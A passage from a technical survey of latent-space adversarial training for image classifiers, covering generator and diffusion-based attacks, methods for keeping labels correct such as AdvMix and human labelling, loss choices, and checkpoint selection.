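The attack on a finished classifier uses five restarts and stops as soon as the predicted label changes. During training, the search runs for all 40 steps. Letting the training search stop early too made little difference for latent attacks, but replacing it with random offsets removed the benefit. The benefit therefore depends more on the gradient than on the exact number of steps.

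The interval $[-2,2]$ is the trusted region in the pseudo-code. It covers about 95% of a standard normal distribution, so the generator was rarely trained on values outside it. Because the radius is only 0.3, this extra projection affects only codes that start near the edge or outside the interval. If an image's own code starts outside, the projection may move it farther than the radius allows.

### Limiting image distance instead of code distance

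A fixed radius in latent space doesn't fix how far the image moves, since that depends on the Jacobian, which varies with the code and the direction. The next section discusses how to choose a radius that keeps labels correct. The alternative is to limit the distance $d$ between images directly:

$$\max_z\;L\big(f_\theta(G(z)),y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d\big(G(z),x\big)\le c$$

This region has no simple projection, because finding the nearest code that meets the limit is itself a hard optimisation problem. A Lagrange multiplier $\mu$ avoids the projection by turning the limit into a penalty of adjustable strength:

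$$\max_z\;\min_{\mu\ge 0}\;L\big(f_\theta(G(z)),y\big)+\mu\big(c-d(G(z),x)\big)$$

If the image is too far away, the bracket is negative, so the minimisation raises $\mu$ until the penalty outweighs the gain in loss. If the image is within the limit, $\mu$ falls towards zero and the loss dominates. Each iteration takes a step up in $z$ and a step down in $\mu$:

$$z\leftarrow z+\alpha\nabla_z\big[L-\mu\,d\big],\qquad \mu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\mu-\beta(c-d)\big)$$

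On the circle, suppose squared distance is limited to $0.299^2=0.089$. With small enough steps, the two updates can settle at $z=0.8$ again. There the loss rises by 0.239 per unit of $z$ and the squared distance by 0.591. The multiplier that balances these rates is their ratio, about 0.40, which is also the extra loss per unit of extra squared distance. If the limit is on plain distance instead, the search has the same solution, but small errors grow and the updates move away from it.

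Jalal and colleagues used the multiplier form to break Defense-GAN on handwritten digits. They started from the code whose image was closest to $x$, and required the $\ell_2$ distance divided by 784, the number of pixels, to be at most 0.0051. Adam updated the code at a rate of 0.05, and plain gradient descent updated the multiplier at a rate of 10,000. The bracket is tiny, so even at this rate an image that exceeds the limit by 0.001 raises $\mu$ by only 10 per step. Their pseudo-code starts $\mu$ at 1,000, but their appendix starts it at −1,000. Only the positive value fits the formula, since a negative multiplier would reward larger distances.

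A multiplier enforces the limit only approximately, unlike a projection. In a related search over pairs of codes for faces, Jalal and colleagues aimed for a mean squared difference of 0.0002 per pixel value and accepted anything below 0.0005. After 10,000 iterations, 93% of the pairs met the limit. A training procedure that uses a multiplier should therefore check the distance of each finished example.

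### Searching a diffusion model

A diffusion model has several variables that can be searched, including the initial noise. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) recovers this noise by running DDIM, a standard deterministic sampler, in reverse. It then applies nearly the same loop as above, with sign steps and a projection onto a ball around the original noise, but adds momentum, which carries over part of each earlier gradient.

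Many attacks run the reversal only partway, which keeps more of the original picture. The attack in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), known as DiffAttack, takes 5 of 20 reverse steps. It then adjusts the partly noised array for 30 iterations using AdamW, a variant of Adam, with a learning rate of 0.01. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), DiffAttack also adds two terms to the objective. One disrupts the model's links between parts of the image and words of the prompt, and the other maintains the image's structure by preserving the links between its parts. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) also alters the array while it contains little noise, to preserve content.

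*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) directly searches the VAE's compressed latent space in Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The gradient passes only through the decoder, with no sampling steps, so the search takes far less compute. But it also skips the denoising network, which is what makes the model's samples realistic. The attack smooths the latent periodically and averages its gradient over random transformations of the image.

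The search can also vary the conditioning vector, which represents the text prompt. *SCA* (2024) observes that gradient methods struggle to make smooth and varied changes to words, because words are discrete. The vector is continuous, which avoids part of this problem, but if the prompt names the object, changing the vector may make the label wrong.

All of these choices except the compressed latent require a gradient through repeated runs of the denoising network. Write $x_N$ for the noise and $x_0$ for the final image. The chain rule gives

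$$\nabla_{x_N}L=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_1}\,\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial x_2}\cdots\frac{\partial x_{N-1}}{\partial x_N}.$$

Backpropagation needs the network's activations at each step to compute that step's factor, so memory grows in proportion to the number of steps. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (Wallace, Gokul and colleagues, 2023) puts the total at about a terabyte for 50 steps of a leading model of the time. A long product of matrices can also shrink towards zero or become extremely large.

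The most direct remedy is to store less and compute more. *Learning Fast Samplers for Diffusion Models by Differentiating Through Sample Quality* (2022) keeps only the partly denoised images between steps and recomputes the network's activations when the backward pass needs them. *DITTO* (2024), a method for generating music, does the same and needs only twice as many network calls. Wallace and colleagues say computation grows much more, by a factor equal to the number of steps, but they assume that memory stays constant. The stored arrays are small compared with the activations, so there is little reason to do that much extra computation to avoid storing them.

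Wallace and colleagues instead use a sampler called EDICT, which has an exact inverse, so the backward pass can reconstruct each intermediate array from the next one and none need to be stored. *DITTO* argues that EDICT takes twice the memory and running time of DITTO's own method, and that EDICT's two coupled chains make sampling less stable. Pan, Liew and colleagues (2023), in *AdjointDPM*, treat sampling as a differential equation and obtain the gradient by solving a second equation backwards, which also avoids storing the intermediate states. *Towards Accurate Guided Diffusion Sampling through Symplectic Adjoint Method* (2023) reduces the numerical errors in the basic version of this approach by using a different integration scheme.

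Newer methods give up the exact gradient. *SCA* uses a "skip gradient", which replaces the whole chain with a constant multiple of the gradient at the end of sampling. Dou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look One Step*, keep the network's gradient for a single step. If $u$ is the network's output, their sampler computes the same image as before but treats every later call to $u$ as a constant, which leaves

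$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_N}\approx I-\frac1N\,\frac{\partial u(x_N)}{\partial x_N}.$$

Dou and colleagues report that their shortcut takes about 90% less computation than full backpropagation. In text-guided face edits, it matched the text better and changed the picture less than the methods of Wallace and colleagues and Pan and colleagues. They suggest that cutting the chain prevents exploding gradients.

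Dou and colleagues also prove that the error is at most $\kappa^2\rho/(1-\kappa)$, where $\rho$ bounds the loss gradient and $\kappa$ measures how much of the difference between two inputs remains after one round of a parallel version of the sampler. The bound is about 1% of $\rho$ if $\kappa$ is 0.1, but half of $\rho$ if $\kappa$ is 0.5. They infer that $\kappa$ is small because such samplers converge within a few rounds, which suggests it but doesn't prove it.

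With 50 steps, the formula's correction to the identity matrix $I$ is one fiftieth of the network's Jacobian. Unless that Jacobian is large, a latent attack pushes the noise in almost the same direction as a pixel attack would push the image. The realism then comes mainly from rerunning the sampler after each step, and much less from the gradient.

Most of these methods edit images or attack trained classifiers, and few produce training data. Even DiffAttack's short sampler needs at least 150 forward passes through the denoising network per image, which is a serious obstacle when training needs new examples at every step.

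### When the search fails

Latent gradients can vanish when a classifier performs well on all realistic images near $x$, a problem that doesn't affect pixel attacks. The classifier's loss is then almost constant along the manifold near $x$, and Stutz and colleagues show that the pixel gradient $p$ must therefore be nearly at right angles to the manifold. The columns of $J_G$ run along the manifold, so the latent gradient $J_G^\top p$ is close to zero. The better the classifier generalises, the weaker this gradient becomes, which fits their finding that on-manifold adversarial examples are harder to obtain.

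Taking sign steps or dividing the gradient by its length keeps the search moving when the gradient is small, but if the gradient is almost zero, its direction may be little more than rounding error. A confident classifier also shrinks the gradient, because cross-entropy flattens as the probability of the correct label approaches 1. Buzhinsky and colleagues avoid this flattening by searching on the margin, which is the correct class's raw score minus the highest other score. Wallace and colleagues deal with gradients that are too large by capping every entry at 0.001.

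The generator produces unreliable images from codes far from the prior, the distribution of codes it was trained on. Limiting each value to $[-2,2]$ works in ten dimensions, where about 63% of random codes meet the limit. In 512 dimensions almost none do, because about 23 values in each code fall outside the interval, and the limit also allows codes twice as long as a typical one. Length is therefore a better guide in high dimensions, and Wallace and colleagues rescale the code to its original length after every step. Buzhinsky and colleagues instead shrink the code before the search, by the factor in their noise formula. In their experiments, shrinking moved images towards average members of the class, so it may also steer the search away from unusual images that would be useful for training.

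Artefacts are harder to deal with, because a high loss can come from a difficult image or a badly generated one. Jalal and colleagues warn that training on too many generated examples can make a classifier overfit to the generator's artefacts, until it does no better than guessing on real images.

Two of the measures that Buzhinsky and colleagues define help to find the source of a drop in accuracy: the classifier's accuracy on plain reconstructions and its accuracy after random changes to the code. If accuracy is low on reconstructions, the generator or the inversion is probably at fault. If it falls only after random changes, the generator may be unreliable near those codes, or the changes may be too large. A drop that appears only under the gradient search is the most promising sign of hard cases, but someone still has to look at the images because the search may have reached artefacts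 that random changes miss.

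## Keeping the label correct

A short move of the latent code, unlike a small pixel change, can alter what an image shows, for example by adding or closing a stroke. Stutz and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten 5 that becomes a 6. A classifier that predicts "6" is then right, but training treats the prediction as an error and adjusts the weights to favour "5".

Gradient ascent produces images that no longer match their original label more often than chance would. It changes the image in whatever way raises the loss against that label, and changing the object in the picture is very effective. If a classifier were already right about every realistic image, the search could find a high loss only where the true label had changed. So as a classifier improves, wrong labels can make up a growing share of its apparent worst cases.

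### Which examples count

Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example for an image with label $y$ as an altered version $\tilde x$ that satisfies

$$f(\tilde x)\neq y\qquad\text{and}\qquad p(y\,|\,\tilde x)>p(y'\,|\,\tilde x)\;\text{ for every } y'\neq y.$$

The definition requires that the classifier get the altered image wrong and that the original label still be the most probable one under $p$, the true distribution of images and labels, rather than under the classifier's or the generator's estimate. It doesn't limit how much the image can change.

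They test it on a problem with two classes and one pixel. Images in one class always have the value 0, and images in the other always have the value $\epsilon$. An adversary who can change the pixel by $\epsilon$ can turn either image into the other. The altered image is then a correct example of the other class, and its original label has probability zero. A classifier that separates the two values therefore makes no mistake, although no classifier would seem robust if the altered image kept its original label.

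Their objection to Tsipras and colleagues' artificial problem rests on the same reasoning. In a version with two features, the first agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the second is normally distributed around 3 for the positive class and −3 for the negative class. If a positive example's first feature is wrong and the adversary moves its second from 3 to −3, the probabilities of the positive and negative labels are in the ratio $0.1\,e^{-18}$ to $0.9$, so the original label is about 600 million times less probable than the other.

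The definition makes sense only for images that could occur in the data, and Stutz and colleagues leave a more general version to later work. A bare majority is also enough, so an image that is a 5 with probability 51% and a 6 with probability 49% counts as valid, although training will treat the label 5 as certain. Since nobody knows $p$ for real photographs, a training procedure can't check the condition directly and has to rely on substitutes.

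### Class generators, small radii and image distance

The substitute that Stutz and colleagues chose is a separate generator for each class. Bayes' rule shows what this leaves out:

$$p(y\,|\,\tilde x)=\frac{p(\tilde x\,|\,y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(\tilde x\,|\,y')\,p(y')}$$

A generator trained only on fives approximates $p(\tilde x\,|\,5)$, the distribution of images within that class. Restricting the search to its outputs makes it likely that some people would draw $\tilde x$ when writing a five. But the same shape may be much more common among sixes, and a search for high loss will tend towards such shapes. One could also invert each finished image with the other classes' generators and discard it if one of them fits better, though Stutz and colleagues do not.

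A small radius in latent space can be used with any generator. It relies on continuity, meaning that a small enough change to the code changes the image only slightly. The safe radius depends on how close the image already is to another class, which a single radius for the whole dataset does not account for. With one VAE-GAN for all classes, even a radius of 0.1 let the search cross class boundaries too often.

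Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, measured these crossings on images whose true label a program can compute. Each image shows a curve, and the label is whether the curve intersects itself. The latent code determines 100 points on the curve, which the program uses to draw the image and compute its label. Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34 classifier on 66 million such images until it labelled 98.75% of test images correctly. They then ran $\ell_2$ latent attacks at nine radii, doubling from 0.01875 to 4.8, and recomputed the true label after every attack.

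Accuracy against the recomputed labels fell to 94.8% at an attack radius of 0.075, then rose at larger radii. Larger attacks changed the true label more often, and many of the resulting images were easy to classify. Training with the old labels would have counted many of those correct answers as errors. When the true label had not changed, the images that were still misclassified also looked ambiguous to people.

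For about 6% of ordinary images, the true label changed somewhere within the smallest radius, 0.01875. The real share could be higher, because the search may have missed closer points where the label changes. Kindermans and Staats guided the search with a separate classifier, trained on curves from a different formula, to keep the estimate independent of the classifier under test. The smallest radius is a quarter the size of the most effective one but is still too large for some images, while an image far from the boundary could move much further and keep its label. A radius can also be set from percentiles of the changes observed in real data, as the section on natural changes describes.

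Limiting the distance between images has a similar weakness, because pixel distance doesn't measure whether a change affects the label. In a 28-by-28 image of a digit with pixel values from 0 to 1, filling a gap of four black pixels with white gives an $\ell_2$ change of 2 and may turn a 5 into a 6. Dimming a stroke of 100 pixels by 0.3 gives a change of 3 but leaves the digit the same. A limit of 2.5 would therefore allow the first change but not the second.

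Measures of visual similarity are not much more reliable, because they measure resemblance to the original image and can't establish which class a person would see. The attack in *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space* (2023) moves a latent code away from the training examples of its own class and towards those of another. Its images still score 0.85 on SSIM, an index of structural similarity that reaches 1 for identical images, or 0.78 when the attacker specifies the new class.

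A distance limit does not guarantee realism. Jalal and colleagues point out that two generated images can be close to each other while neither is close to a real one. They also note that a poor generator needs a looser limit to cover the same real images, which allows a stronger attack and may make the classifier too defensive.

### AdvMix and label-irrelevant codes

AdvMix, the method of Gowal and colleagues, restricts what the search may change instead of how far it may go. It splits the latent code into a part $z_\parallel$ that can affect the label and a part $z_\perp$ that should not. The assumption behind the split is

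$$P(y\,|\,z_\parallel,z_\perp)=P(y\,|\,z_\parallel).$$

Once the first part is known, the second part, $z_\perp$, adds no information about the label. This is a weaker assumption than $z_\perp$ and the label being unrelated. If most sevens in a dataset are green, colour and label are correlated, but the assumption still holds as long as shape alone determines the digit. It fails for a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7, because green ink would then be evidence for a 7.

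Training keeps $z_\parallel$ and searches over every plausible value of $z_\perp$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\tilde z_\perp\in\mathcal Z_\perp}L\big(f_\theta(G(z_\parallel,\tilde z_\perp)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

If the assumption holds and the generator keeps the two parts separate, every candidate keeps its label, even when it looks nothing like the original photograph. The second part of the latent code can come from a different image. AdvMix takes the label only from the image that supplies $z_\parallel$, unlike mixup, a common form of data augmentation that blends two images pixel by pixel and their labels in the same proportion.

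StyleGAN provides an approximate split, because its early layers mostly control pose and shape and its later layers mostly control colouring. After inverting a photograph with the recipe described earlier, the published code runs the following search:

1. Keep the first 8 of the image's 18 style vectors.
2. Draw a random code, pass it through the mapping network, and use the result for the remaining ten vectors.
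3. Take seven sign steps of 0.005 up the gradient of the classifier's loss, changing only those ten vectors and keeping each entry within 0.03 of its starting value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for five random codes, and return the image with the highest loss found, or the reconstruction if nothing exceeded its loss.

The text and the code differ slightly on where the fine styles begin. Gowal and colleagues give the range for their face experiments as 128 to 1,024 pixels, but the code treats the last ten style vectors as fine. StyleGAN uses two vectors per resolution, starting at 4 by 4 pixels, so those ten take effect from 64 by 64 upwards. A lower starting point gives the search more control over the image's content, which makes the independence assumption riskier.

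Gowal and colleagues measured the value of the search by comparing AdvMix with RandMix, which fills in the fine styles from a single random code without optimisation. AdvMix keeps the worst of five draws and also refines each draw by gradient ascent, but they do not test these two differences separately.

Color-MNIST gives every digit class its own average colour in the training set and colours the test digits at random, so a classifier that relies on colour does badly on the test set. Gowal and colleagues varied the spread of colours within each class and trained a new StyleGAN on each version of the training set. At every spread, AdvMix and RandMix both had higher clean accuracy than ordinary training, mixup and standard adversarial training. Colour is irrelevant to the label here, so these results show how the method performs when its assumption holds.

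When the generator produced all colours about equally, AdvMix scored 99.2% and RandMix 99.1%. Training the generator mostly on zeros made the colours of the other nine digits rare, and the scores fell to 98.8% for AdvMix and 97.6% for RandMix. Gowal and colleagues attribute the small gap to the fact that every colour in the set mixes red, green and blue, so the network can learn about unseen colours from familiar ones.

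The experiment described earlier, which used only pure red, green and blue, removed that help. RandMix then lost much of its accuracy as red came to dominate, while AdvMix lost almost none. With 99.9% red digits, five random draws would include another colour for only about one image in 200, if the generator matched its training data. The gradient steps therefore probably contributed too, along with the choice among draws. With a balanced generator, however, RandMix was ahead by about 3.5 percentage points. Gowal and colleagues suggest that adversarial training is less stable. If so, random mixing would be the better choice when the generator already covers the variations evenly.

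On the CelebA face dataset, they used a pretrained StyleGAN and classifiers for four attributes. They name only smiling and withhold the other three as sensitive. The last column below gives accuracy on smiling after AdvMix's own search, with ten random draws per test image.

| Training method | Attribute 1 | Smiling | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 | Smiling, after the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
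| Ordinary | 96.5% | 90.2% | 83.5% | 78.1% | 18.6% |
| Standard adversarial, 4/255 | 95.3% | 91.1% | 81.4% | 76.6% | 60.9% |
| Standard adversarial, 8/255 | 95.2% | 89.3% | 79.5% | 74.4% | 56.2% |
| RandMix | 96.7% | 90.4% | 84.5% | 76.4% | 23.5% |
| AdvMix | 97.6% | 92.3% | 85.7% | 79.5% | 74.6% |

For smiling, AdvMix lowered the error rate from 9.78% to 7.71%, a relative cut of 21%. It also had the highest clean accuracy of the five methods on the other attributes, whereas RandMix did slightly worse than ordinary training on attribute 4. Choosing examples adversarially therefore helped more on faces than on evenly coloured digits. Gowal and colleagues infer that the test photographs differ slightly from the training photographs in their fine styles. The results after the search favour AdvMix because it trained against the same search.

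It is harder to judge whether the labels stayed correct, because Gowal and colleagues did not ask people to label the altered faces. They list skin tone and make-up among the things AdvMix changes, and such changes could make CelebA's labels for heavy make-up and hair colour wrong. Three of the attributes are anonymous, so readers can't check that colouring is irrelevant to them. On attribute 4, the search fooled the ordinary classifier on all but 0.23% of the test images. The classifier may be very fragile, or the alterations may have changed the faces' correct labels.

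Even for smiling, the correct label depends on what "correct" means. The altered faces that the ordinary classifier classified as smiling tended to have brighter skin and rosier cheeks. Gowal and colleagues think they resemble flash photographs, in which people smile more often. If so, brightness is real evidence of a smile when the mouth is hard to read, and it would count under Stutz and colleagues' definition. AdvMix trains the classifier to ignore it. That is sensible if the label should depend only on the face, and it protects the classifier in settings where flash and smiling don't go together. But whether the label should depend only on the face is a choice about the task, which can't be settled by using a generator. Gowal and colleagues concede that separating the variations that should affect the label from those that shouldn't is "rarely possible", because it isn't always known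 which are which.

### Asking people

The direct way to check a label is to show the image to someone. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, had to do this because their attack starts from a random code instead of a labelled photograph. They used an AC-GAN, a GAN whose generator $g$ takes the intended class as an extra input and trains alongside an auxiliary classifier $c$ that predicts the class of each image. To make an image of class $y_s$ that the attacked classifier $f$ assigns to class $y_t$, they minimise

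$$-\log f\big(y_t|g(z,y_s)\big)+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\big)-\lambda_2\log c\big(y_s|g(z,y_s)\big).$$

The first term fools the attacked classifier. The second penalises any of the $m$ latent numbers that moves more than $\epsilon$ from its random starting value, which keeps the examples varied. The third rewards images that the auxiliary classifier still assigns to the intended class, so it serves as an automatic label check. The check is weak because the two classifiers learn from overlapping data and may make the same mistakes. *AT-GAN* (2019) adds that an image can satisfy the auxiliary classifier without looking realistic to a person. Song and colleagues set the third term's weight to zero in their experiments on handwritten digits.

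Five annotators from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled each image without being told its intended class. They could choose "N/A" if it didn't look like any class. The majority vote decided the label. On real MNIST digits, 99.6% of the majority votes matched the official labels, so the procedure adds little error.

Song and colleagues generated 1,000 examples per digit against each of two classifiers with certified protection, a mathematical guarantee against small pixel changes. Annotators confirmed the intended label for 86.6% of the examples in one set and 88.8% in the other, but for only 48.3% and 57.3% of the examples of the digit 1. In a training set made of these images and their intended labels, more than one label in ten would be wrong or meaningless, including about half of the labels for the digit 1. A method can therefore have a high overall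 average and still handle one class badly, even when the generator receives the class as an input.

Attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class, this time against adversarially trained classifiers, gave similar results. Annotators confirmed the intended label for 85.2% of handwritten digits, 84.2% of house numbers and 91.1% of faces, which were labeled male or female. Song and colleagues do not report how often people agree with the labels of the generator's ordinary outputs, so it isn't clear how many of the mismatches came from the generator rather than the search.

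They do offer a theoretical reason to blame the classifier when it disagrees with the generator. A generator has few inputs and many outputs, while a classifier has many inputs and few outputs. If the entries of their Jacobians were independent and bounded, a small change to the latent code would typically alter each pixel only slightly, but these changes could add up to a large change in the classifier's scores. Trained networks may not satisfy this assumption, and the argument concerns typical behaviour, so it helps little with a class like the digit 1.

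Majority votes also hide disagreement. All five annotators agreed on only about half of the images, with some variation between datasets. An image can also look unrealistic even when its class is recognisable. When Song and colleagues paired real digits with examples generated against one of the certified classifiers, annotators picked out the generated image 76.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the examples instead came from a pixel attack strong enough to fool that classifier about as often, annotators picked out the altered image 92.9% of the time.

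Later checks were smaller. In its figures, *Generating Out of Distribution Adversarial Attack using Latent Space Poisoning* (2020) prints a human label next to the classifier's for sample digits, which illustrates the attack but gives no error rate. For *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Learning* (2019), ten people answered yes-or-no questions about latent-space examples made from 50 handwritten digits and 50 faces, including whether each example was sound and whether it resembled the original. Blind labelling, which Song and colleagues used, is a stricter test of the label, because someone who has just seen an original 5 may accept an altered version that they would have called a 6 on its own.

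### Effects of wrong labels on training

Wrong labels should lower clean accuracy, and more so as the radius grows. There is little evidence from training to test this. Stutz and colleagues found a slight loss with their all-class generator, but they did not report results for a series of radii, which would show where accuracy starts to fall.

In the circle example from the previous section, suppose the true label is positive wherever the first pixel is positive, and the training codes are spread evenly around the circle. The two label boundaries then lie at $z=\pm\pi/2$. A search with radius $\eta$ can move any image within $\eta$ of a boundary across it, but the image keeps its old label, which is now wrong.

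Images pushed from one side then mix with images pushed from the other. Within $\eta$ of each boundary, exactly half of the adversarial images are labelled positive and half negative. A classifier trained only on these images can do no better there than assign both labels a probability of 50%. The affected strips cover a share $2\eta/\pi$ of all codes, and guessing gets half of them wrong:

| Radius $\eta$ | Codes near a boundary | Clean accuracy |
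|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 6.4% | 96.8% |
| 0.3 | 19.1% | 90.5% |
| 0.6 | 38.2% | 80.9% |

Adding real images helps. If they make up half of every batch, as in Stutz and colleagues' training, two thirds of the images at each point in the strips have the correct label. The best classifier then gives the correct label a probability of two thirds there, so its clean accuracy stays at 100% and the wrong labels only lower its confidence near the boundaries. A real network has limited capacity and trains on few examples near any boundary, so it may lose accuracy too, but its confidence is likely to fall first. Checking confidence on unaltered images near a class boundary can therefore reveal wrong labels that don't affect clean accuracy.

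Lower confidence is sometimes appropriate, though. On the circle every image has a definite label, so a probability of two thirds is wrong. But if three annotators call a digit a 5 and two call it a 6, a probability of about 60% for 5 would be reasonable, and training on the label 5 as certain would make the classifier overconfident. Comparing the classifier's probabilities with the annotators' votes would distinguish the two cases. Song and colleagues collected such votes, but they used their examples only to attack classifiers, not to train them.

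## Training the classifier on the examples found

Each training step runs the latent attack on a batch of images, then adjusts the classifier's weights to lower its loss on the resulting examples. The latent codes are loaded from storage because the images were inverted before training began.

```
Input:  images x with labels y and stored codes z, frozen generator G,
        classifier f with weights θ, learning rate γ

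for each epoch:
    for each batch (x, y, z):
        λ* ← latent attack on (z, y) against the current f
        x' ← G(z + λ*), from here on a fixed image
        ℓ  ← training loss on x', and on x if the loss includes it
        θ  ← θ − γ · gradient of ℓ in θ
    every few epochs: test f on held-out images and save θ
return the saved θ with the best held-out score
```

Some generators, including the VAE-GANs of Stutz and colleagues, contain batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages over a batch. Freezing such a generator means fixing these averages as well as its weights, because otherwise the same code would give different images in different batches. If training randomly flips or crops an image, it should apply the same flip or crop to the generator's output during the search, because the stored code describes the image as it was at inversion.

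The pseudo-code treats $x'$ as fixed, although the search result $\lambda^*$ depends on the weights $\theta$. Danskin's theorem justifies this. If $\lambda^*$ is the only exact maximiser, then

$$\nabla_\theta\max_{\lambda}L(\theta,\lambda)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\lambda^*),$$

so the update can ignore how $\lambda^*$ would change with the weights. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, use the theorem to solve a simple Gaussian version of the latent problem exactly. For a deep network the search finds only an approximate maximum, so the update is approximate too.

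To see what one update does in the circle example, suppose the classifier's score is $\theta_1$ times the first pixel plus $\theta_2$ times the second, starting from $\theta=(1,0)$. The search has moved the code from 0.5 to 0.8, where the image is $(0.697,\,0.717)$. With a learning rate of 1, the update gives $\theta=(1.232,\,0.239)$. The loss on the adversarial image falls from 0.404 to 0.305, and the loss on the original image falls from 0.348 to 0.264. An update on the original image would have lowered them to 0.319 and 0.270. The adversarial update reduces both losses more here because the classifier was less sure of the adversarial image, which made the gradient larger.

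### Choosing the loss

The simplest loss uses only the latent examples:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{latent}}=L\big(f_\theta(G(z+\lambda^*)),\,y\big)$$

This is the min-max problem itself, so every update goes towards hard cases. The drawback is that the classifier never sees a real image and depends entirely on the generator's quality. A mix with clean images reduces that dependence:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mix}}=(1-\mu)\,L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\mu\,L\big(f_\theta(G(z+\lambda^*)),\,y\big)$$

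Stutz and colleagues' half-and-half batches correspond to $\mu=\tfrac12$. Jalal and colleagues also give the clean loss an adjustable weight, in a version of their method that searches over pairs of codes. On synthetic letters and handwritten characters, Stutz and colleagues found that replacing the clean half with more latent examples made little difference. Their generators were good on both datasets, so the clean half may matter more with a worse generator. For pixel attacks, the strength of the training attack mattered much more. Stopping the search at the first wrong prediction raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

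To protect against both kinds of attack, Lin and colleagues add a pixel-attack loss. Write $\hat x=G(z)$ for the reconstruction and $\delta^*$ for the result of the pixel search:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dual}}=L\big(f_\theta(\hat x+\delta^*),\,y\big)+L\big(f_\theta(G(z+\lambda^*)),\,y\big)$$

The latent term covers changes in content, and the pixel term covers fine noise that the generator can't produce. The two searches run separately, so no training image contains both kinds of change, although an attacker could combine them. Adding the losses gives larger gradients than averaging them would. Lin and colleagues kept the optimiser settings from their single-attack runs, so if their code adds the losses as the formula does, a small part of the difference between methods could come from larger updates.

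They also adapt TRADES, a variant of standard adversarial training that separates accuracy from stability:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{TRADES}}=L\big(f_\theta(\hat x),y\big)+\beta\,L\big(f_\theta(\hat x),f_\theta(\hat x+\delta^*)\big)+\beta\,L\big(f_\theta(\hat x),f_\theta(G(z+\lambda^*))\big)$$

The last two terms penalise disagreement between the classifier's predictions on the clean and the altered image. Both searches now maximise this disagreement instead of the loss against the label. The advantage is that $\beta$ directly controls the trade-off between stability and clean accuracy, with higher values favouring stability. Lin and colleagues used $\beta=6$ for TRADES with pixel attacks alone.

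The search for examples under this loss needs a random start, because the two predictions are identical when the image is unchanged and the gradient of their disagreement is zero. The penalty doesn't solve the problem of changed labels, since training still pushes the prediction for the changed image towards the one for the original. The formula also assumes that the clean image is the reconstruction. With a real photograph $x$ in its place, the latent penalty would include any disagreement caused by poor inversion. Penalising that disagreement might help the classifier treat photographs and reconstructions alike, but could also make it ignore details that the generator has lost.

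*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses a diffusion model without searching over its latent codes. It adds a term to the adversarial training loss that aligns the classifier's internal features with the diffusion model's, and reports consistent improvements across datasets.

### When to start and how often to search

A classifier with random weights gives the search little useful guidance, since its loss gradient has almost nothing to do with what the images show. A warm-up on ordinary images avoids wasting searches at this stage. Xiao and colleagues began both pixel and latent training after ten epochs of ordinary training in their MNIST experiments. A warm-up should also help the TRADES loss, because an untrained classifier's predictions are poor targets for the altered images.

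Fine-tuning starts from a classifier that is already trained. According to Lin and colleagues, Jalal and colleagues' method takes a classifier that has been through standard adversarial training and continues training it on generated examples. The classifier could lose its robustness to pixel attacks if the new examples no longer include any. Keeping a pixel term in the loss, or alternating between pixel and latent-space attacks as Jalal and colleagues do, should reduce that risk.

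Training can run a new latent attack for each batch, as Lin and colleagues do, or reuse examples from an earlier search. A stored example is a worst case only for the classifier that the search attacked, and after a few updates the current classifier may already get it right. A compromise is to store the offset $\lambda^*$ for each image and start the next epoch's search from it with fewer steps. Each search then takes less computation but explores less than it would from a random start, so occasional random starts would still be sensible. The offsets need little storage. For the 69,480 training images of OM-ImageNet, offsets of 512 numbers take about 0.14 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and offsets in W+ take about 2.6 gigabytes.

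*Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) trains a conditional VAE that takes a photograph and a latent vector and returns an altered photograph, such as a blurred or foggy one. The VAE needs no stored latent codes, so the classifier's training loop takes only images and labels.

| Work | Search steps in training | Epochs | Clean images in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
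| Stutz and colleagues | 40 | 20 | Half of each batch |
| Lin and colleagues, latent only | 1 or 5 | At most 20 | None |
| Wong and Kolter | 7 | 100 | None |

### Choosing a checkpoint

Adversarial training can suffer from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack falls on held-out images while the training loss keeps improving, so the final weights aren't always the best. Wong and Kolter therefore set aside 2% of the CIFAR-10 training images and planned to keep the checkpoint that did best on them. For every method they compared, the best checkpoint was the final one. They think their cyclic learning rate, which rises to a peak and then falls, probably helped to prevent overfitting.

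The best checkpoint depends on what the classifier is for. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a classifier trained with one-step latent attacks labelled 79.2% of real test photographs correctly, against 73.9% for one trained with five-step attacks. Under a 50-step latent attack on reconstructions, the five-step classifier did better, with 27.5% correct against 20.2%. If these were two checkpoints of the same run, choosing by clean accuracy would favour the one-step classifier, while choosing by latent robustness would favour the five-step one.

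Clean accuracy should be measured on real images, because accuracy on reconstructions can rise as the classifier adapts to the generator. If robustness to both kinds of attack matters, a stricter score counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. The final test must use different images from those used to choose the checkpoint.

### What training costs

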